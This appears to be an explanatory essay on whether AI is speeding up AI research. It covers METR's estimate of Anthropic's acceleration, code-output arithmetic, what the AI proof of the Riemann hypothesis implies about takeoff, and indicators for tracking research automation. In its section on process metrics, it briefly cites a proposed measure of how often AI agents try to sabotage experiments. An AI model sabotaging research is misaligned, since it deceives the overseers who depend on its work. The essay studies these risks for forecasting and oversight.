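The reason is that people change how they spend their time. If code is useful only alongside other work, they write what they need and move on, so an eightfold rise in code requires AI to have made coding extremely fast, which frees a lot of time for the other work. If code can replace other work, people spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce eight times as much. The two effects nearly cancel when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

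Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. The uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

A more serious problem is that eight times as many lines may not mean eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is roughly 2. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic had reached 2.5 times its old level by late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it, and then rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters.

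People may also write code that is barely worth having, because AI makes it so easy. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to draw all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. In a larger example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but the company says nobody would otherwise have done it. Counting it as four years of labour saved would therefore greatly overstate what it added to research.

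Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone give an uplift of about 2.5, although colleagues at METR disagree with some of the assumptions. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model's estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

This estimate is useful because it doesn't depend on benchmarks. With the exponent of 0.55 on labour that Kwa takes from Greenblatt, an uplift of 2.5 makes software improve about 1.66 times as fast. If software supplies two thirds of progress, capabilities rise about 1.4 times as fast. Code output from the spring therefore suggests an AI-driven acceleration somewhat below METR's central estimate for October, but well within its range.

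### More of Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic also tracks how much of the work AI does. Claude writes most of the merged code, and in May it succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose to 26% by August.

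That is a large rise, but by Amdahl's law, even doing 26% of the work instantly would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because AI also helps with the supervised work, or smaller because people delegate the less important tasks first and spend time checking the results. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code.

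The company's estimates of its overall speed-up have gradually risen. In April, it said AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. In its August risk report, it said its research was significantly faster but still not twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reported. It had also become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. By late September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

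OpenAI's agents also complete far more research tasks than they did in March, so more than one company has seen this change. But nobody has published an assessment comparable to METR's of OpenAI's overall acceleration.

### Could something else have caused it?

Hiring could explain a speed-up of a few percent, or perhaps a few tens of percent, especially if Anthropic recruited unusually good people. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But AI labs were already growing quickly before October 2025, so hiring at the usual rate would only have maintained the old pace. On Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace through hiring alone would require at least six times as many researchers as Anthropic's earlier growth would have produced, before accounting for the difficulty of managing them.

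METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Kaplan's figures support this. So does a METR staff member's remark, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a very large part of the acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli argues that compute for experiments accounts for much of the change. With the exponent of 0.45 from Tadepalli's model, a lab with twice its usual experiment compute would improve its software 37% faster without any help from AI. Davidson, by contrast, writes that only labour has grown faster than before. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how its research compute has grown.

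New training methods can also speed up progress. In data from 2023 onwards, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, and the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models. These models jumped ahead of the others and then improved two to three times as fast. This acceleration was as large as the one METR describes, and it happened without AI doing much of the research. The arrival of reasoning models can't by itself explain why progress sped up again after October 2025, since labs were already using them by then. But another improvement in reinforcement learning could have had a similar effect, whether people or AI discovered it.

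Tuning to benchmarks could make the index rise faster than real ability. Constant tuning would raise the index at the same rate before and after October 2025, so tuning could explain a speedup only if it intensified. That is plausible, because labs now train heavily on checkable tasks, the kind most benchmarks contain. The models at the top of the index also fell short in Hong's tests on real work. However, METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less than its rivals do.

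The last possibility is that Anthropic was unusually slow before October 2025, which METR acknowledges could exaggerate the later acceleration. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than its measured pace in that period, the speed-up falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x.

A slow baseline and new training methods are the hardest of these explanations to rule out with public data. Together with some extra hiring, they could account for a large part of the measured acceleration, perhaps more than the 20% that METR allows for them. They are much less plausible as a full explanation, because they don't account for the eightfold rise in code or for researchers running experiments they used to skip. An AI-driven speed-up by a factor of 1.3 to 2 fits both the index and the code figures, and METR, which saw more evidence than anyone else outside the company, favours the upper part of that range.

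### From faster research to a feedback loop

Cotra thinks that the speed-up should compound by default, since better models speed up researchers further, and that naively extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

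Davidson is more cautious and breaks the loop into three links. A more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. Davidson now considers the first link much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a big increase in useful labour.

The second link has passed a partial test. If σ between labour and compute were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, but on Cotra's assumptions, doubling the overall pace takes at least a 2.5-fold increase in effort. So if AI really did double the pace, experiments must be less of a bottleneck than a σ of 0.5 implies. This reasoning works only to the extent that AI caused the acceleration. Anyone who attributes the acceleration to a new training method can't infer anything about bottlenecks from it, though Davidson points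 out that they should be more optimistic about the third link, because the same effort produced more progress than expected.

Compute could still become a bottleneck later, when labs have much more AI labour per chip. Davidson always considered this the most plausible form of the objection, and one year of progress at about twice the speed cannot rule it out. Davidson concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating once AI does all the research, but expects full automation to make it two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

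## How much does a famous proof tell us about takeoff?

METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to reach its estimate. Most people have only public events to go on, and the most striking one of 2026 was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is evidence that a takeoff is near only to the extent that such a proof is more likely if a takeoff is near than if it isn't.

In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a takeoff will begin within two years, or odds of 1 to 4. They think AI had a 30% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 if a takeoff is near, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The proof was then three times as likely if a takeoff is near, so the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If they had put AI's chance at 25% when a takeoff isn't near, the proof would have been only 1.2 times as likely if one is, and the probability would rise to 23%.

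None of these inputs comes from data. There has never been a takeoff, so nobody can measure how often AI proves famous theorems shortly before one. But the arithmetic shows why two people can find the proof equally astonishing and draw very different conclusions.

Surprise alone doesn't determine the ratio. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems by the end of the year, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Someone who had put the two chances at 3% and 1% instead of 30% and 10% would have been far more surprised by the proof but would still end up at 43%, because the ratio is the same.

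The ratio also depends on what one expects if no takeoff is near. AI progress might be slowing down. Or AI might become superb at tasks whose results a program can check and stay mediocre at everything else. It could then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but, in Williams's example, struggle to plan a wedding. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about as likely in this second scenario as it is in a takeoff. The numbers below are again invented.

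| What the future holds | Probability before the proof | Chance of a proof in 2026 | Probability after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff is near | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| AI excels only at checkable tasks | 40% | 20% | 65% |
| AI progress is slowing | 40% | 1% | 3% |

The proof makes the third future very unlikely and the other two more likely. But the second is still twice as likely as the first, as it was before the proof. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI was about to stall, but it does little to rebut the view that AI would excel at proofs and little else.

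### Did the problem happen to suit AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof a warning sign, but he had earlier given a good reason to distrust such signs. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he described "adverse selection against AI accomplishments". People don't know in advance how much intelligence a task takes or how easily a machine can find a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people overestimated most.

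In 2026 he replied to this objection by saying that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. If so, commentators didn't wait to see which problem was solved and then declare it a milestone. But the kind of selection he described in 2017 is still possible, because people had named many milestones. If they had named ten, and each had an independent 10% chance of being reached by a shortcut, there would be a 65% chance of at least one being reached that way.

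The examples that writers cited after the proof are also mixed. Andrew Sutherland's 2024 remark fits Yudkowsky's claim well, but an older example does not. Williams traces the Riemann hypothesis's special status among people who worry about AI to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. In that story the proof is a harmless-looking assignment, and nobody treats it as a sign that dangerous AI is near.

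A better reason to take the problem seriously is that people expected a solution to require new ideas. In March, Terence Tao said mathematicians prize such problems because they are "pretty sure" that a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. According to Alpöge, the proof did combine two very different ideas, though he was the one who directed Claude toward that approach.

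A person working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a draft proof of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it turns out to be right, the hypothesis was within reach of one person in 2026. The AI proof would then be weaker evidence of abilities beyond those of the best mathematicians, though Alpöge and Claude would still have been remarkably fast.

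### Search, guidance and hints

In *Dumbo Could Already Fly*, Hoel (2026) raised several more objections in response to the unit distance result in May. He suspects that OpenAI tried its model on many of Erdős's open problems until it solved one. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a typical problem, a lab that tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. The same model would look hopeless to a lab that tried only ten. To learn much from the success, an outsider would need to know how many attempts failed.

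This objection applies less to the Riemann proof because it concerns one particular problem, although Alpöge and Claude may have tried many approaches to it. Even if they did, needing a lot of search doesn't count much against self-improvement, since a lab can search for faster kernels in the same way, as AlphaEvolve does, provided that each test takes few resources. The human guide's skill is a bigger limitation, because a proof that needed a skilled guide is weak evidence that AI could run a research cycle by itself.

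Hoel's main complaint is the lack of a control. To show that a new model is more capable, a lab has to show that earlier models could not have done the same thing. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to reproduce the disproof. Hoel read the transcript and found few hints. Ma told the model that a disproof existed, asked it for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one. Hoel suggests that OpenAI's expensive new model may simply have learned to produce the disproof without that kind of encouragement.

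The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier, which is a real improvement even if an older model can make them with help. Ma's hint also helped more than Hoel acknowledges. Erdős had thought his own construction was essentially the best possible, and his authority may have pointed people in the wrong direction. A model that has been told a disproof exists can look for one with the assurance that it is there to be found, whereas anyone working on an open problem has to guess which side is right.

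Claude's failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August is the closest thing to a control. But the model wasn't the only thing that changed between August and November. Alpöge's timeline starts in October, when OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's argument, and Alpöge also supplied a direction. A lab could separate these influences from the change in model by giving the August model the same starting point and guide.

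In May, Hoel asked why many more problems weren't being solved if the public models were so close to such results. This doubt did not last, because OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October.

If Hoel is right that older models could do more than anyone had asked of them, a famous result is weaker evidence that AI has improved quickly in recent months, which is what a takeoff requires. But it would also mean that models used by millions of people can have abilities no one has noticed, so public achievements may lag well behind what AI can do.

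### Calm markets

Mowshowitz's post on the proof has a section titled "The Market Does Not Care". If a takeoff were near and investors could tell, shares of companies that sell chips or own data centres would probably jump. The lack of a jump is some evidence against a takeoff.

It is weak evidence, though. A theorem about prime numbers earns no revenue, so the proof would move prices only if investors followed the whole argument from theorems to AI research and found it convincing. Some may have already expected rapid progress and seen no reason to revise their expectations. The jump in the betting market on P versus NP is no stronger evidence of what the proof implies.

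### Chess, Go and the Mathematical Olympiad

People have treated earlier achievements as signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human ability across all kinds of thinking. Before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, some thought a computer chess champion would require progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky concluded that the match had mostly taught people a fact about chess, that a machine can play it superbly without techniques that generalise. Chess programs kept improving, but the rest of AI gained little from them.

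Progress in Go looked more ominous. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, Yudkowsky thought its designers had applied fairly general methods to one game. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disagreed, crediting the human team that had framed the problem. He noted in 2020 that AlphaZero, a successor that learned Go in hours, had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

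Both had a point. AlphaGo never did anything except play Go, but part of its method, having a neural network practise against a clear measure of success, was later used to make language models good at proofs and code. The language models themselves had to come first, and they came from a separate line of research. People who took AlphaGo as a sign of what this kind of training could do were right, though they had to wait most of a decade to see it.

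The International Mathematical Olympiad came next. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* uses a gold medal there as its typical example of an event that could have served as an alarm, if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. They never agreed, and AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 without causing much alarm. The result was an excellent predictor of AI's progress in mathematics, as AI disproved Erdős's conjecture ten months later and proved the Riemann hypothesis six months after that. It was a much less reliable predictor of progress elsewhere, since the best models of late 2026 still fell short in Epoch AI's tests on real work.

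In each case, the method was a better guide to what came next than how famous the achievement was. By that standard, the Riemann proof deserves more weight than Deep Blue's victory, because Claude is a general language model that also writes most of Anthropic's code. But three milestones are far too few to establish a statistical rule. Yudkowsky remarked that we would need to watch a thousand Earths go through similar events to learn whether a computer Go champion reliably arrives ten years before AGI.

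### A theory of quantum gravity

A scientific breakthrough might seem better evidence of takeoff than a theorem, because science depends more on judgement about which ideas to pursue. Three days after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford physicist Chandrasekaran completed *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (2026), which proposes a quantum theory of gravity, a goal physicists have pursued for most of a century. Chandrasekaran credits "detailed, back and forth collaboration with GPT-6 Astra" for several of the calculations and proofs. The work took many months and about 400 million tokens, which OpenAI paid for. At the rate Chan and colleagues use for AI researchers, that is 800 working days' worth of tokens.

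The proposal uses the gravitational data on the light rays that form the boundary of a finite region of spacetime to describe that region. A "gravitational clock" measures how far the rays travel before they reach the region's edge, and gravitational waves delay the rays. Chandrasekaran argues that if the clock's reading has an upper limit, only finitely many independent quantum states fit inside the region. From this he obtains the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole. He calls an explicit calculation of how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other "an important test" and leaves it for future work.

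The heads of OpenAI shared the paper widely. Within days, the physicist Oppenheim (2026) replied in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that it "doesn't even come close" to establishing such a theory. Oppenheim had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this general approach and check the paper against each. Of the 21 obstacles they listed, the agents judged that the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and does not mention the other seven. Oppenheim knows the field well but did not check every detail of the agents' work.

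Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, examined the central argument and found gaps in two steps:

- The first step has to show that some states stay below the clock's limit. In a simplified version of the theory, Mogni proves that none do. As the calculation resolves shorter distances, the uncertainty principle pushes the lowest possible reading past any limit. Whether the full theory avoids this is still open.
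- The second step has to show that the number of states is finite. It relies on a sum over states, and Mogni shows that one such sum is finite only if the number of states already is. Oppenheim likewise thinks the proof assumes what it sets out to show.

Neither critic proves the theory false. But physicists have no equivalent of Lean, so a reader cannot quickly tell a discovery from a mistake that looks like one, and Oppenheim expects more "false alarms".

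A claimed discovery is much weaker evidence when nobody can check it. Suppose a correct theory of quantum gravity had a 3% chance of appearing this year if a takeoff is near and a 1% chance if it isn't, while an impressive but wrong theory had a 20% chance in both cases. A correct theory would be three times as likely if a takeoff is near. A theory that nobody can check would be only 1.1 times as likely (23% against 21%), so its appearance would raise a 20% probability of a near takeoff to less than 22%.

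If physicists confirmed such a theory, it could be stronger evidence than any theorem, because no research program could have guided the AI to the right assumptions. But confirmation might take years and perhaps require new experiments, and a takeoff could happen first.

### Why smoke is not an alarm

Even strong evidence may fail to make people act. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students responded 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when two actors in the room pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Each student was trying to look calm while checking whether the others looked worried.

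Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. People still leave the building when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving. He predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, only signs whose meaning people could always dispute.

The reaction to the Riemann proof fits this prediction. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported two days later that Silicon Valley leaders were warning of a loss of human control and calling for limits on AI. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, and Williams concluded that nobody knows whether it foreshadows faster progress. People disagreed about what the proof meant, so it did not work as an alarm, but their disagreement doesn't make it weaker evidence.

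The essay also gives a reason to distrust the sense that a big development is far off. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People who don't yet see how to do something feel much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. The failed forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are another example. But such stories are about developments that did arrive, and many experts who said "fifty years" were right.

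### Choosing canaries in advance

Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. Etzioni wanted an equivalent for AI. His article of 2020, reprinted with a point-by-point reply in *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence is about...”*, proposed four canaries:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, including what to learn and which data to collect
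- cars that drive themselves as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients and handle complications as well as read scans
- AI that passes limited tests of conversation and common sense

For the last of these, Etzioni told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't help, apparently because it couldn't tell whether "it" meant the trophy or the bag. Today's chatbots handle such questions easily, so that canary has died. The first is harder to judge because the agents in Chen and colleagues' study chose their own training methods and created data, but people chose the goal and the benchmarks.

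Etzioni thought that once a canary died there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. His critic objects that these canaries would die only when human-level AI was already close. If preparation takes many years, it has to start while the canaries are still alive. The critic compares Etzioni's plan to cutting pandemic funding until a local outbreak begins.

The absence of a warning sign is also less reassuring than Etzioni assumed. In the first example above, the proof raised the probability of a takeoff from 20% to 43%. With the same inputs, reaching the end of 2026 without a proof would have lowered it from 20% to only 16%, because AI would probably have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis this year even if a takeoff were near.

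Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a three-step method for choosing them. Experts first list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that does every task better than people. They then draw a diagram of which milestones depend on which. Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones that many others depend on. One past example is the training of networks with many layers, which arguably led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition.

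Cremer and Whittlestone prefer this to asking experts for dates, because a date doesn't explain why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Dates can also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a survey of 352 researchers that Yudkowsky cites, the typical forecast was 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 121 years until they could fully automate every occupation. The diagram can also mislead, because experts who misunderstand how abilities depend on each other will draw the wrong arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype.

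### Was the Riemann hypothesis a good canary?

The proof was not a canary by Cremer and Whittlestone's definition, because hardly anything in AI research depends on knowing that the hypothesis is true. It would sit at the edge of the diagram with no arrows leading out. But a canary in a mine is useful because it reacts to the gas before the miners do, even though it doesn't cause the gas. Similarly, the proof could be a sign of some ability that a takeoff also needs, such as completing a very long argument without a mistake.

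A useful symptom of takeoff has to be hard to dispute. The Riemann hypothesis did extremely well by this standard because Lean can check a proof. None of Etzioni's canaries has such a clear criterion for success.

A useful warning sign also has to be rare when the danger is absent. This is the proof's main weakness, because an AI that excelled only at checkable tasks could have produced it too. The sign must also come early enough for people to respond. Nobody knows whether the proof did, because nobody had worked out how soon a takeoff might follow it.

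The Riemann proof was therefore a very good signal of AI's ability in mathematics but a mediocre signal of takeoff. It was also not the first signal that autumn. Suppose OpenAI's release in October had already tripled someone's odds of a takeoff, raising the probability from 20% to 43%. Tripling the odds again for the Riemann proof would give 69%, but that would count much of the same evidence twice, because once AI had proved hundreds of well-known results, including a weaker form of the hypothesis, the full proof was much more likely whether or not a takeoff was near.

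## Which indicators would show a takeoff?

Showing whether progress is getting faster requires taking the same measurement before and after the change, so a single event such as a famous proof isn't enough. Researchers have proposed measuring what AI can do, how labs divide research between people and AI, how quickly new models improve, and how prices and wages respond.

### Ability: the time horizon

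The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
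2. The model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It usually finishes several times faster than a person, and its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

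*Automating AI Research* (May 2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, traces the rise in models' time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In November, METR published results on a set of tasks that included much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a month of work by the middle of 2027 and a year by the middle of 2028.

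Such growth would be extraordinary, but it would not by itself be a takeoff, because the horizon was already doubling about every four months. A doubling time that keeps shrinking would signal a takeoff.

Even a soaring horizon could be a false alarm. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd describes a common view that the horizon should eventually shoot up, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should manage several months too. If so, one new skill could cause the jump without any feedback from AI research. A reader of the post doubted the premise, pointing out that a junior programmer who handles multi-week tasks well can't necessarily lead a project lasting years.

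### Why the horizon is getting harder to read

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, partly because there are too few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to 13 months of growth at the latest rate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Adding longer tasks helps, but the figures for how long people take to do very long tasks are often guesses.

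Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with these uncertainties included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This stability is reassuring for anyone looking for acceleration, unless METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts. Those tasks would then look too short, and the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it really does.

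A bigger problem is that the time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A series of models that improved steadily would pass through the easier range quickly and appear to accelerate. Frontier models crossed that range in about 2023 and 2024, so the unevenness may explain part of the faster growth that METR saw from 2024, but not the growth after models had crossed it.

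A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required. Todd gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% reliability and one hour at 80%. Extending the same curve to 99% gives about eight seconds, but that is far outside the data, and METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure 99% reliability. High reliability still matters, because an AI that runs research without supervision would need to be reliable, or at least good at noticing its own failures.

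The widest gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from the capability index with data from inside two companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from which tasks staff choose to delegate, but METR's own tests also show weak judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The horizon could reach several months while AI still chose poor research questions.

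### Process: who does the research

Even a very capable model changes little if researchers don't use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking its use and effects. (The paper on intelligence explosions by Chan, Winter and colleagues is a separate paper.) Several of the metrics concern oversight, such as how often AI agents try to sabotage experiments. Others show more directly whether AI is taking over research and development.

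One indicator is how AI researchers spend their time. Software would sort what is on their screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and checking AI's output. A shift from doing the work to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. Chan and colleagues give no figures. To measure this, labs would first need the software and a way to protect staff privacy.

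Time use alone doesn't show how much faster the research goes. In Kwa's calculations from Anthropic's code output, the labour uplift would be almost the same whether coding took up 17% or 83% of the time.

The capital share of research spending is easier to calculate:

capital share = compute costs for research / total research spending × 100

The capital share of a lab's spending should rise as AI replaces human labour. Compute makes up roughly two thirds of OpenAI's spending, according to Ho and Whitfill's figures. But suppose a lab spends $2 billion on compute and $1 billion on everything else, a capital share of 67%. If compute becomes 30% more expensive and the lab buys the same amount, the share rises to 72% with no extra automation. A larger training run would also raise it.

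A more useful figure would be how much compute a lab uses to run AI agents for its own research, compared with how much it uses to serve customers. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking this, but they rate the data as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how a lab uses its resources.

A lab's headcount is a poor early sign of a takeoff. While AI still needs people for some tasks, it can make each person more valuable, so the lab might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without researchers.

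The 14 metrics don't include the share of contributions made by AI, but Anthropic has a similar measure, the share of work that AI completes with only high-level supervision, which was 26% in August. The result depends on how a company divides up and weights the work. Counting merged code instead would give more than 80%.

The share of work done by AI can also barely change at the most important moment. A rise from 95% to 99% is only four points, but it increases the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law from 20-fold to 100-fold. Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about all the metrics they list. A single human task, such as setting the direction of research, could limit overall progress until AI learned to do it, and progress could then accelerate with little warning from the metrics.

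For that reason, a lab's rules about what AI may do without approval could be more revealing. A lab that lets AI start a large training run trusts it with a decision that commits a lot of money and scarce compute. The lab could easily list these permissions, but the list would miss cases where people approve whatever the AI suggests.

Trials can test uplift more directly, but many developers no longer want to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing people using two different AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

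METR could repeat the trial with each new model and multiply the speed-ups, so two successive speed-ups of 1.8 times would make a total of about 3.2 times. If the speed-up per month rose, that would be an early sign of takeoff. But the trial was a pilot with a single, clearly scored task, so it can't show whether AI helps people choose better projects.

### Output: how fast models improve

A takeoff is a rise in capabilities well above the earlier trend, so the most direct indicator is the slope of a line fitted through the best scores on a capability index over time. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reported a record ECI score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's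 own index has been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that capability scores lack a proper unit like the degree Celsius, so a steeper rise in scores may only mean that points have become easier to gain.

Faster progress may also be narrower than it looks. The three measures on which Epoch AI found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives models no external tools, showed no clear change. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

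Algorithmic efficiency is the best indicator of a software intelligence explosion, because it leaves out the effect of having more chips. It measures how much less compute a lab needs to reach the same result. Recent estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2.5-fold to more than sixfold. If the true figure is sixfold, doubling the pace would raise the yearly gain to 36-fold, because each sixfold gain would take only six months.

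The estimates differ so much that a real acceleration could go undetected. Part of the problem is that efficiency depends on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older type of network, in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times as much compute. A lab that trains bigger models can therefore seem to have found better algorithms. Efficiency can also improve in the sense that models need less compute to reach an old level of performance, while the best achievable score stays the same.

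The third indicator of output is generation time, or how long one turn of the loop takes. A lab could calculate it from the dates its researchers began using each model. Using public release dates, Todd counted less than three months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and another two months to Mythos Preview.

Releasing models more often is not enough to speed up progress. If a lab releases twice as many models and each brings half the improvement, the pace stays the same. Some models that seem to be separate generations may be versions of the same model, as dprkay suspects of two pairs in METR's data. Labs can also improve a model's scaffold without replacing the model, and a list of model release dates would not show that improvement.

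### How long a doubled pace takes to notice

Ordinary variation between models can hide a doubling in an index's pace three months after it happens. If an index that has been rising 14 points a year suddenly doubles its pace, three months later it is only 3.5 points above the old trend. Fable 5.2 alone beat the previous record by five points. On Anthropic's similar index, the models in each of the two pairs that dprkay matched differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points, even though they apparently shared the same underlying model.

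The gap after *t* years is 14 × (*m* − 1) × *t* points, where *m* is the new pace divided by the old one. The table assumes an analyst would want to see a six-point gap before believing that the pace had changed.

| New pace relative to the old one | Gap after three months | Time until the gap is six points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 points | 17 months |
| 2 times | 3.5 points | 5 months |
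| 3 times | 7 points | 2.6 months |
| 10 times | 31.5 points | 17 days |

A gradual change takes longer to see. If the pace rose steadily from 14 points a year to 28 over 12 months, the gap would be less than half a point after three months and would take 11 months to reach six points.

A very fast takeoff would be obvious in the data, but only once there was a new model to test. If progress were ten times faster, a model that arrived after two and a half months would already be 29 points better, about two years of progress at the old rate. Outsiders may find out even later. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. At that pace, a 47-day delay would cover 15 months of progress at the old rate.

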